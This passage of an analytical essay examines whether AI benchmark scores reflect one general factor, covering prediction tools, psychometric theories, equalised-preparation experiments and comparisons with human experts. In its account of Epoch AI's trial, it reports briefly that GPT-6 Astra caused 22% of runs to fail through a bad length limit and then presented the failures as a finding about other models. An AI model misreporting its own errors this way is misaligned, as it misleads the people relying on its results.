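Claude models and competition mathematics are therefore at opposite ends of this component, as in Burnham's analysis. But the two components differ on agentic tasks. Claude models stood out for these in Burnham's data, whereas here tasks that require an agent to search the web are at the opposite end from Claude.

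The age of the benchmarks may explain part of this. Two at the mathematics end are contests from 2026, while the coding end includes MBPP+, a set of short programming problems that is several years old. Older models mostly have scores on older benchmarks, so the completed table uses an estimate of how Claude 3.5 Sonnet would do on a 2026 contest. Some of the apparent difference between coding and mathematics could therefore be a difference between generations of models.

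For predicting scores on a benchmark, closely correlated benchmarks matter more than benchmarks on the same subject. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid every other benchmark in the target's category, such as all the other mathematics tests, predictions did not get significantly worse (p = 0.73 or higher), but they did get worse when the researchers hid benchmarks that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more. This is consistent with Desai and colleagues' results on benchmark labels.

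### A small median error can hide large misses

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a prediction tool, BenchPress, that describes each model with three numbers, one for its average level and two for its strengths and weaknesses. When they hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

The median error does not depend on how large the biggest errors are. For example, errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 20 and 40 points have a median of 4 but an average of nearly 11. BenchPress also has a few very large errors, and its typical error is about 40 times as large for the least predictable model as for the most predictable. Its predictions are worse for models that are weaker, have few scores or don't closely resemble any other model. Specialised models, which a single score describes worst, are likely to be in the last group, so the method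 is least reliable for them.

Measurement error probably accounts for some of the 4.6 points, so a more sophisticated method may not help much. The researchers also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models, without any names, and asked it to predict the hidden score. Its median error was almost the same, at 4.7 points. With the names included, its error fell to 3.5 points, but it may have memorized some of the published scores.

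Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for a small set of benchmarks that could predict scores on the rest. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (a programming contest site), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five had a median error of 4.55 points.

The median error of 3.93 is too low for two reasons. The researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, so predictions from those five might be less accurate for other models. They also counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. If all 84 models had scores on all five, 420 of the 2,604 errors, or 16%, would be zero by definition. 3.93 would then be the 40th percentile, not the median, of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict.

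The same problem affects their test on newer models. For each of 27 models released between DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.1, they trained BenchPress only on models released earlier. They then gave it a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and had it predict the rest.

| Scores revealed | Median error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points |
| 5 | 4.83 points |
| 10 | 2.57 points |

The median error again includes the revealed scores, each counted as an error of zero. For a model with 30 scores, revealing ten makes a third of the errors zero, so the reported median is the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 hidden scores. The improvement from five revealed scores to ten is therefore much smaller than it looks. This problem barely affects the result for one revealed score, which shows that a single benchmark predicts the rest poorly.

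BenchPress's predictions put two models in the right order on a benchmark 83.8% of the time, or 92.1% of the time when their true scores are at least five points apart. For models within five points of each other, as leading models often are, these figures imply that the order was right only about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. The 56% is approximate because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks.

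### Differences between developers

Amin examined a simpler case, using one benchmark to predict another. Across the 34 frontier models, whose scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.72, the line that best predicts the science score is

GPQA Diamond = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, for which the line predicts a score of 87.9 on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. It scored 91.3, which is 3.4 points above the prediction. A typical error is about 8 points, and 95% of models should have science scores within 16 points of the line.

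A model's distance from the line depends partly on its developer. Anthropic's models averaged 6.9 points below it, meaning they were better at coding than expected from their science scores, while Google's averaged 5.5 points above it. But models from the same company can differ a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line, while Opus 4.6 was above it. GPT-5.4 moved up 7.8 points relative to the line when it used more computing power to answer, so some of these differences come from how much a model reasons rather than from what it has learned.

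Amin also fitted a separate line for each company, and the slopes differ fivefold. Among Google's models, each extra point on SWE-bench goes with 1.15 more points on GPQA Diamond, but only 0.23 more among DeepSeek's. Amin interprets the slope as a measure of how well a company's training turns progress in coding into progress in science.

The data are too limited to support that interpretation. The slopes for Google and DeepSeek each rest on about five models. If the correlation within a company is 0.87, the lowest value Amin reports, the margin of error on a slope from five models is about as large as the slope, so the two companies' true slopes could be the same. Like the correlations within companies, the slopes reflect newer models being better at both benchmarks. Ceiling effects also flatten the slopes for companies whose models already score around 90% on GPQA Diamond.

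### Looking at individual questions

All these analyses start from benchmark totals. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses right and wrong answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The questions came from six benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval (which tests whether a model follows precise instructions) and MuSR (which tests looser reasoning).

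Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures, including one with only a general factor and a bifactor model, which adds a separate factor for each benchmark. They tested how well each structure separated right answers from wrong ones in data they had held back, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The general factor alone scored 0.90, and the bifactor model scored 0.95.

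One dimension explains much of the variation in scores, but each benchmark also measures some narrower ability. These narrower abilities do not perfectly match the boundaries between benchmarks. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, some of the more flexible structures still fitted well. Some of the patterns that the single dimension leaves unexplained therefore cut across benchmarks, or come from the way the questions were asked.

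The general factor depended strongly on model size. On the statistical model's scale, a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by 1.05 but lowered the factor specific to IFEval by only 0.08. Using a chat template, the standard format for conversations, was associated with a rise of 1.82 in the IFEval factor and a fall of 1.03 in the MuSR factor. Making a model better at following instructions may therefore raise its leaderboard average without making it more capable in general, and may even make it worse at something else.

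This matters most at the top of the leaderboard. Ranking the models by their general factor gave an order similar to the leaderboard's, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

Some of that reshuffling was inevitable. Models usually reach the top of any ranking through specific strengths and luck as well as general ability, and many entries on this leaderboard are near-copies with nearly equal scores. The new ranking also adjusts for who submitted each model and how they had tuned it, so it doesn't measure only what the benchmarks have in common. Still, a place in the top 1% was poor evidence that a model was among the most capable in general.

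### When one number is enough

A single number works well for tracking progress over several years. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons, which measure how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while a typical single benchmark explained 62%. Models released years apart differ so much in overall capability that their particular strengths barely affect the comparison.

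Choosing between two models is harder, especially when their ECI scores are close. Suppose each model's strengths and weaknesses typically move its score on a benchmark up or down by 8 points, about the size of the prediction errors in Amin's data. The table shows the chance that the model with the higher ECI also scores higher on a given benchmark, if both models score near the middle of the benchmark's range.

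| Gap in ECI | Benchmark with WeirdML's slope | Benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 64% | 82% |
| 5 points | 81% | 99% |
| 10 points | 96% | over 99% |
| 20 points | over 99% | over 99% |

The index is nearly always enough to choose between two models that are 10 or more points apart. With a gap of two points, like the one between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, the higher-scoring model will often be the wrong choice for a particular task. These odds assume that we know nothing else about either model. Someone choosing between those two for software engineering would do better to use the separate software index, on which Fable 5.1 scores higher.

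A second dimension recovers some of what the single number misses. Several factors also did slightly better than a plain average in Zhu's prediction test. But two or three numbers still can't reliably separate models within a few points of each other on a benchmark, so a close choice requires testing both models on tasks like the intended work. A specialised model also needs this testing, whatever its ECI, because its overall level is a poor guide to its performance in its best subject.

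## Why do benchmark scores rise and fall together?

Benchmark scores rise and fall together partly because some models get far more computing power and data than others. It is much less clear whether the extra computing power and data build one ability that helps on every benchmark or many separate abilities at once. Either would produce a strong general factor, so correlations alone aren't enough to tell which is happening. Some researchers gave every model the same practice for a test before testing it. In small open models, this strengthened the general factor and roughly halved the second dimension.

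### Four explanations from research on people

Spearman thought that one underlying capacity, g, causes people's performance on every test. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes this as the view that the benefits of a higher g carry over from task to task. Psychologists still disagree about what this capacity would be. Spearman proposed mental energy, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations* lists mental speed as one alternative.

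The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that the correlations don't require any such capacity. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent elements that vary equally from person to person. Each test draws at random on 500 of them, and a person's score is their sum. About 250 of the first test's elements will also be in the second test. The correlation between the two scores is

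shared elements / √(elements in the first test × elements in the second test)

which is 250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5. Twelve such tests would all correlate at about 0.5, and the first component would explain 54% of the variance, much as it does in people. But any one element has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of being in all twelve tests, so most likely no element is common to all of them.

Thomson tried a version of this with dice. He and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys, then scored each boy on ten "tests" by adding up a particular set of the dice for each test. No die counted towards more than five tests. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24. The resulting correlations passed the check that Spearman used as proof of a general factor. Thomson also compared the expected correlations with those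 from a similar set of tests that did have a general factor. The two sets of correlations differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand people to tell them apart.

Thomson had arranged the overlaps deliberately, and he warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) goes further and argues that Thomson's theory only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. The example with 1,000 elements gives this some support. A person's total across all the elements is only a sum, but it correlates with every test at √0.5 ≈ 0.71, the same loading that a single general factor would have.

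*Measuring mental capacity* reports that Spearman's and Thomson's models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different things about how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), an online note, suggests a test that doesn't rely on correlations. If a single factor determined people's expected scores on ten tests, those scores would lie along one line in a ten-dimensional space, while Thomson's elements could put them anywhere. But Spearman's theory also includes abilities specific to each test, which would move scores off the line too.

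The two theories do make different predictions about training. Improving a single shared capacity would raise scores on every test, while improving one of Thomson's elements would raise them only on tests that use it. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, the sampling theory also implies that the correlations would disappear if each test measured only one thing, though such tests appear impossible to make.

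In mutualism, a theory that van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well can learn more mathematics from books. Suppose each of two abilities ends up at the level it would reach alone plus a quarter of the other ability's final level. If the levels they would reach alone are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the final levels correlate at 2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25²) = 0.47.

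Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a newer version of Thomson's theory that combines narrow processes with executive ones, such as controlling attention and keeping a goal in mind. A wide range of tests require the executive processes, so someone who keeps losing track of the question will do badly on both algebra and vocabulary.

In the sampling, mutualism and process overlap theories, g exists as a statistic but not as a single thing in the mind, as Krakauer points out. In the terms of *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g would then be a consequence of test performance instead of its cause.

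### The deep world and the contingent world

Krakauer suggests that the general factor in language models is closer to Spearman's if it comes from a shared mechanism, such as the way the models are built or the training goal of predicting text, and closer to Thomson's if it comes from shared training data or just from later models being better. Ilić and Gignac propose something more like an executive process. In their data, a set of mathematics questions had the highest loading on the general factor (0.96). They think this may be because precision and the ability to correct errors over many steps also help with other tasks.

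Epoch AI's Greg Burnham, who found the "Claudiness" component, describes two extreme possibilities. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve performance only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes completely separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

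AI has looked like each of these worlds at different times. DeepMind's AlphaGo could beat the best human players at Go but couldn't do anything else. Early large language models learned to predict fairly unselected web text and then did well on language tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

Differences in developers' budgets can produce a strong general factor even when the skills being tested are unrelated. Suppose eight developers spend money on three such skills. Each million dollars spent on a skill adds one point to that skill and nothing to the others, so the scores below are also the amounts spent, in millions.

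| Developer | Coding | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| F | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| G | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| H | 60 | 60 | 80 |

Across all eight developers, every pair of skills correlates at 0.80, and the first component explains 87% of the variance. This general factor is as strong as the one on many real leaderboards, but it comes only from differences in budget. Among the four developers with large budgets (E to H), the skills don't correlate at all.

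To tell the two worlds apart, we would have to change how a developer divides its money. If F moved $20 million from law to coding in the contingent world, its coding score would rise by 20 points and its law score would fall by 20. In the deep world, neither score would change, because F would still spend the same total on the shared ability.

Burnham counts Claude's combination of strong agentic coding and weaker mathematics as slight evidence for the contingent world, but that pattern rules out only complete transfer from coding to mathematics. Coding training could have greatly improved Claude's mathematics and still left it weaker than that of a model whose developer worked on mathematics directly.

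### Achievement or intelligence?

Psychologists distinguish achievement, meaning what someone has learned, from intelligence, which includes the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Language models train on so much text that few test questions may be unfamiliar to them. Ilić and Gignac therefore ask whether their general factor measures achievement or intelligence.

In 2011, after IBM's Watson system beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a challenge in which computers would take a new set of IQ tests in two rounds. In the first, programmers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests. In the second, the computer would have to organise the information itself, using only the algorithms it already had. Detterman would count only success in the second round as intelligence.

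Ilić and Gignac think modern language models may meet the second standard to some extent, because developers know not to train models on the benchmarks used to evaluate them. But models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations, and Ilić and Gignac leave the question open, calling their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid choosing. Krakauer says they concluded in favour of achievement, which is not quite right.

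Achievement can easily produce a general factor. A developer with more data and computing power can cover more law, chemistry and programming, and its model will beat smaller ones on all three without being any better at unfamiliar problems. This would fit the contingent world, and also Thomson's theory if the elements were facts and procedures. A general factor of intelligence would fit the deep world better, and it should still appear when no model is better prepared than the others.

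### Giving every model the same preparation

Models differ in how much they have practiced the kinds of question on a benchmark, even if none of them has seen the actual answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this can make one family of models look better than another. To correct for it, they trained every model on the same relevant examples before testing it. Most of the abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models then no longer did.

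Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same remedy to 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used 24 benchmarks that came with at least 1,000 training examples. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on questions left out of its training.

| | Tested as released | After equal training |
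|---|---|---|
| Average rank agreement between benchmarks (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| First-component share, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Second component's share, all models | 13% | 7% |
| First-component share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |
| Second component's share, Qwen models only | 9% | 2% |

A Kendall's τ of 0.52 means that the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on another about 76% of the time. At 0.76, this rises to 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and agreement between benchmarks in different subjects became almost as high as agreement between those in the same subject.

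Much of the second dimension in these models therefore reflected differences in preparation. Zhang and colleagues describe the scores after equal training as "essentially rank one", meaning that a single dimension is enough to describe them. This fits the Qwen models but somewhat overstates the case for the full set, where the second component still accounts for half of the variance that the first leaves unexplained. The Qwen models all come from one company and range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so we would expect them to differ mainly in scale.

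Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the models predict text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. Among base models, the ranking on this task before any extra training agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after it (τ = 0.78). The extra training could not have affected these predictions, so this is good evidence that something general was already there. For models trained to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51. The separate text-prediction factor that Burnell and colleagues found may therefore come partly from instruction training.

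The models' scores on the first component rose with the computing power used in their original training, but this doesn't show whether the general factor comes from one ability or many. More computing power could strengthen a single ability, or it could let a model learn more of everything in its training text, as in Thomson's theory.

The extra training may also have done more than equalise preparation, since it included up to 50,000 examples per benchmark, enough to teach some real skills as well as the question format. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate copy for each benchmark, so their results show how well a model can learn each task on its own. A company releases a single version that has to do all the tasks, and getting better at one could make it worse at another.

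### Does the result hold for stronger models?

This experiment is hard for anyone outside the leading companies to repeat at the frontier, because some commercial providers don't make it easy to train their models further. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who found a second dimension in the public scores of models tested as released, warn that a third could emerge as companies release new models. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some of this second dimension reflects preparation, but we can't tell how much from models so small and old.

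Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied models trained to reason at length, though these were also small. They started with Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model, and versions of it that other researchers had trained further. In the published results, the further-trained 7-billion-parameter versions outscored the original by an average of 27 percentage points.

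Wang and Heckel then prepared every version in the same way with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. They first used a single problem with its correct answer. They then used the benchmark's own questions without the answers, and rewarded the model for giving the answer it reached most often over many attempts. After this training, the 27-point gap almost disappeared.

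They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But they prepared the original model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that some of the improved versions had received. The original model may therefore have caught up by learning the same reasoning skills, not just by getting used to the test. In either case, it needed very little help to close the gap, so most of the ability must already have been there. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model and kept its advantage.

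Preparation also matters outside mathematics. On a clinical diagnosis benchmark, base models did poorly at first, but after the same kind of preparation they were about as accurate as human doctors. A low score on an unusual test can therefore mean that a model doesn't understand what the test requires, even if it has most of the knowledge it needs.

*Leaderboard Incentives*, a game-theory paper from 2026, considers how developers would respond if everyone tested models this way. In the game it analyzes, each developer can spend money to raise its benchmark score without improving its model. Under ordinary testing, the game has no stable outcome, because some developer always gains by changing its spending. With equal training before the test, it has exactly one stable outcome, which ranks models by their true quality. However, the proof assumes that each model has a single underlying quality,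 so it isn't evidence that such a quality exists.

### Does training in one field help in others?

The most direct way to distinguish the explanations is to train a model in one field and measure how its scores change in others. Wang and Heckel's main comparison doesn't test this, because both the training and the tests were in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's lasting advantage shows that some training does more than make a model familiar with a test, but it doesn't show that the benefits extend to other fields.

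Developers' spending provides some indirect evidence. According to Burnham, they are investing heavily in specialised data, including reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. An environment, such as a simulated accounting system, is a set of practice tasks with a way to score the results. Burnham thinks this spending may be stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is, because in the deep world a developer could train on whatever data was cheapest. But he also notes that developers could be buying specialised data even if its benefits carry over very well to other tasks.

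Suppose a training environment for one field raises a model's score by 10 points in that field and by 3 points in every other field. If the gains add up, a developer who buys environments for ten fields raises the score in each by 10 + 9 × 3 = 37 points, 27 of them from transfer. A developer who wants to lead in accounting should still buy the accounting environment, because it raises the accounting score more than three times as much as any other environment does. Heavy spending on specialised data is therefore evidence that transfer is incomplete, but it is consistent with a lot of transfer.

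Another approach is to test models on a skill they are unlikely to have practised. Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark whose questions haven't leaked into training data, and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. They should in the deep world, but would have no reason to in the contingent world, because nobody would have paid to develop the skill. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, though, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to get more attention, which could make unusual tasks look less related to general ability than they are.

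The results so far are mixed. Scores on Beaty and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet puzzles correlated moderately with creativity, which suggests that at least some general ability extends to unfamiliar problems. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices were almost unrelated to scores on standard benchmarks, but that result covers few models and also depends on how well they interpret images. Results like these would be easier to interpret if every model practiced the format first, as Wang and Heckel had models do for clinical diagnosis.

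### What happens if developers specialise?

Suppose one leading company starts to concentrate on coding, another on mathematics and another on law. The explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | What improves when a company trains only on coding | What happens among the leading models |
|---|---|---|
| One capacity (the deep world) | Everything | Their ranking stays similar on every benchmark |
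| Overlapping elements | Benchmarks that share elements with coding | Less related benchmarks become more separate |
| Mutualism | Coding first, then abilities that build on it | Gaps open, then narrow if general training continues |
| Shared executive processes | Every task that needs those processes, if coding practice improves them | Scores stay linked on tasks that strain those processes, such as long projects |
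| Separate skills (the contingent world) | Coding only | Benchmarks separate as soon as budgets diverge |

The mutualism explanation depends on how companies build their models. Reading can help a child learn mathematics for years, but a model usually stops learning once it is released. Better coding could then help with mathematics only through later training, for example if the company used the improved model to write practice problems for its successor.

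The truth may lie between the deep and contingent worlds, with part of each gain in one skill carrying over to the others. Across the four developers with large budgets in the earlier table, the three skills are uncorrelated if nothing carries over. They correlate at 0.58 if 30% of each gain carries over to each of the other two skills, and perfectly if everything does.

We can measure transfer from the correlations among leading models only because one of the four developers spends more than the others. Suppose instead that three developers each spend $180 million, with $80 million on a different favourite skill and $50 million on each of the other two. Every pair of skills now correlates at −0.5, whether nothing carries over or half of each gain does. The coding specialist, however, leads its rivals in coding by 30 points if nothing carries over and by only 15 if half does. Negative correlations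 among the leading models would therefore be compatible with a lot of transfer. We could learn more from the lead a company gains by spending extra on a field, but companies rarely publish how they divide their training budgets.

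## Would a strong general factor make AI superhuman at everything together?

A strong general factor would not by itself make AI superhuman at everything at once. The factor describes how models differ from one another, whereas being superhuman depends on how a model compares with people. Suppose three models and a group of human experts take an algebra test and a set of visual puzzles.

| Test taker | Algebra | Visual puzzles |
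|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 5 |
| Model B | 75 | 10 |
| Model C | 90 | 15 |
| Human experts | 70 | 80 |

Among the three models, the two tests correlate perfectly, and one component explains all the variance. Model C still beats the experts by 20 points in algebra and trails them by 65 on the puzzles. If we add the experts as a fourth test taker, the correlation falls from 1 to −0.09, because their scores don't follow the models' pattern.

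Standardising removes differences in average score between tests, so a test that every model does badly on can load on the general factor as strongly as one that every model does well on. A test on which every model scores zero has no variance, so it can't correlate with anything and drops out. Ilić, for example, removed every test on which too few models beat guessing. The tasks that AI is worst at are therefore the least likely to be in the battery.

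Models can also have superhuman scores when the general factor is weak. Suppose four later models score (92, 92), (92, 96), (96, 92) and (96, 96) on the two tests. The correlation between the tests is zero, so there is no general factor, but all four models beat the experts on both.

### A fixed order, not a single date

If one general capability determined every score, each task would have a crossover, the level of general capability at which a model matches human experts. In the example, Model B is the first to pass the experts in algebra. If each new model kept gaining 5 points on the puzzles, the first to match the experts there would come 14 models after Model B. A perfect general factor fixes the order in which AI overtakes people at different tasks, but the intervals between crossovers can be very long.

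The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a rough idea of how long AI could be ahead of experts in one subject but behind them in another. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, a rise of about 1.6 points a month. At that pace, if models matched experts in one subject at a score of 140 and in another at 190, the two events would be about two and a half years apart.

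For AI to overtake people at everything at about the same time, models would need to start from a similar position relative to people on every task and gain on them at a similar rate. No ability could get stuck below the human level while the others kept rising. The benchmarks would also have to represent the work people do, because a general factor found in exam questions might not extend to running a project.

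### Gaps that closed in 2026

Some of the best-known gaps between AI and people closed within months. OpenAI's launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra*, one of the year's strongest models, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels. *The Epoch Brief* reported in October 2026 that the best models were winning over 90% of runs at the lowest difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win it.

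The same model's scores on tests of other abilities are further from the maximum. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These figures don't include a human score on the same tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the model is better or worse than people, and the same is true of most benchmark results.

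The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to solve this problem by placing human test takers on the scale behind the ECI. Leading models did better than experts who took the same benchmarks under time limits. The lab claims only that the models match or exceed experts' accuracy on closed-ended benchmark tasks, and it plans to add harder tests that reflect the messiness of real work. The time limits also favour the models, since experts usually do better with a day to check references than when they have to answer at once.

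### Easy questions and consistent answers

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in models' abilities by testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so a model that gets one right by luck or memory will often fail another.

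The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and for every family they gave a right answer at least once in four attempts. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently right answers across repeated attempts and variants, these five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between being right at least once and being right consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

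Arithmetic explains much of this fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 20 in a row only 54% of the time. People would also make occasional mistakes on hundreds of easy questions, so the model's consistency should be compared with theirs rather than with 100%. But compounding errors still matter in real work, where a task may have 20 steps and one error can ruin the result.

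Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That percentage depends partly on how many questions involved images, but Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text. If a model misreads a picture, thinking longer may not help. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with this, because those games use simple coloured grids instead of photographs.

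*Humanity's First Exam* exaggerates how uneven the models are through its choice of questions. It includes a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would seem absurd to an ordinary person. An exam made up of questions that people get wrong and models find easy, such as multiplying long numbers, would make people look just as uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that surprising weaknesses still exist, but not how common they are across the tasks a model might have to do.

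### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI tested the link between benchmarks and work more directly by giving models tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first full round, which took place in October and covered 11 tasks and six models. Staff graded each result against a list of requirements they would apply to a human employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

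Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean the models were 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer at all. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, even though it had plenty of examples to copy.

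A second round in November tested newer models. Hong found that none of the six models, including the two that lead the ECI, reached the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, although the two roughly tie on the index. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. The best result was on a data centre analysis, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

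Both companies' new models had a higher ECI than the ones they replaced, but only Anthropic's did better on Epoch AI's work. The two rounds may not be strictly comparable, since Epoch AI drops tasks that models have mastered. It had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. But changes in the tasks can't explain the 17-point gap, since it is between two models in the same round.

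Chance could explain part of the gap. If the difference between the two models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, results from 11 tasks would be consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. Epoch AI's work is also a narrow sample. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the test by Kan and colleagues, who chose fields where they expect AI to matter most and left out others such as government and real estate. So the two models tie on one measure, and each leads on a different one.

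Hong's results also show why a model can score well on average and still complete no task to the required standard. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The share of tasks that AI can do alone would stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, even if its underlying ability improved steadily. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, so the exact figures will differ. But a model that still fails every task may be much closer to passing many of them than it appears.

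Freelance work may be near the start of this kind of rise. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of the improvement comes from better software for running the agents. Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on about five projects in six, though many of its scores on other benchmarks were near the maximum.

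### Unevenness as a matter of taste

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives a more favourable account of the same model. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition, and he calls it "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

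Mollick chose varied challenges for the model. From a single request, it worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions for this use, and wrote six games for it. When he asked it to launch a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

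The model also recreated a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless series of web pages and tests. When he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game about ringing bells. The model could fix each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it found none of them on its own.

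Mollick thinks the unevenness no longer consists mainly of simple errors, which makes it harder to describe. His examples and Hong's findings both suggest that models are weak at judging whether a piece of work is good. Few of the benchmarks in factor studies would detect this weakness, because most have predefined correct answers. However, Mollick had no scoring system, and he admits that it is sometimes hard to tell a weakness in the model from a difference in taste or a vague request. His account suggests what to measure next, but it can't show how large the gap is.

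### Measuring a profile

A capability profile lists a system's strengths and weaknesses separately, so that a strong average is not mistaken for strength everywhere. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a profile based on research on human intelligence. It defines AGI as a system with at least the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, adapted from the broad abilities identified by Carroll and Horn, out of 10 points each.

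| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
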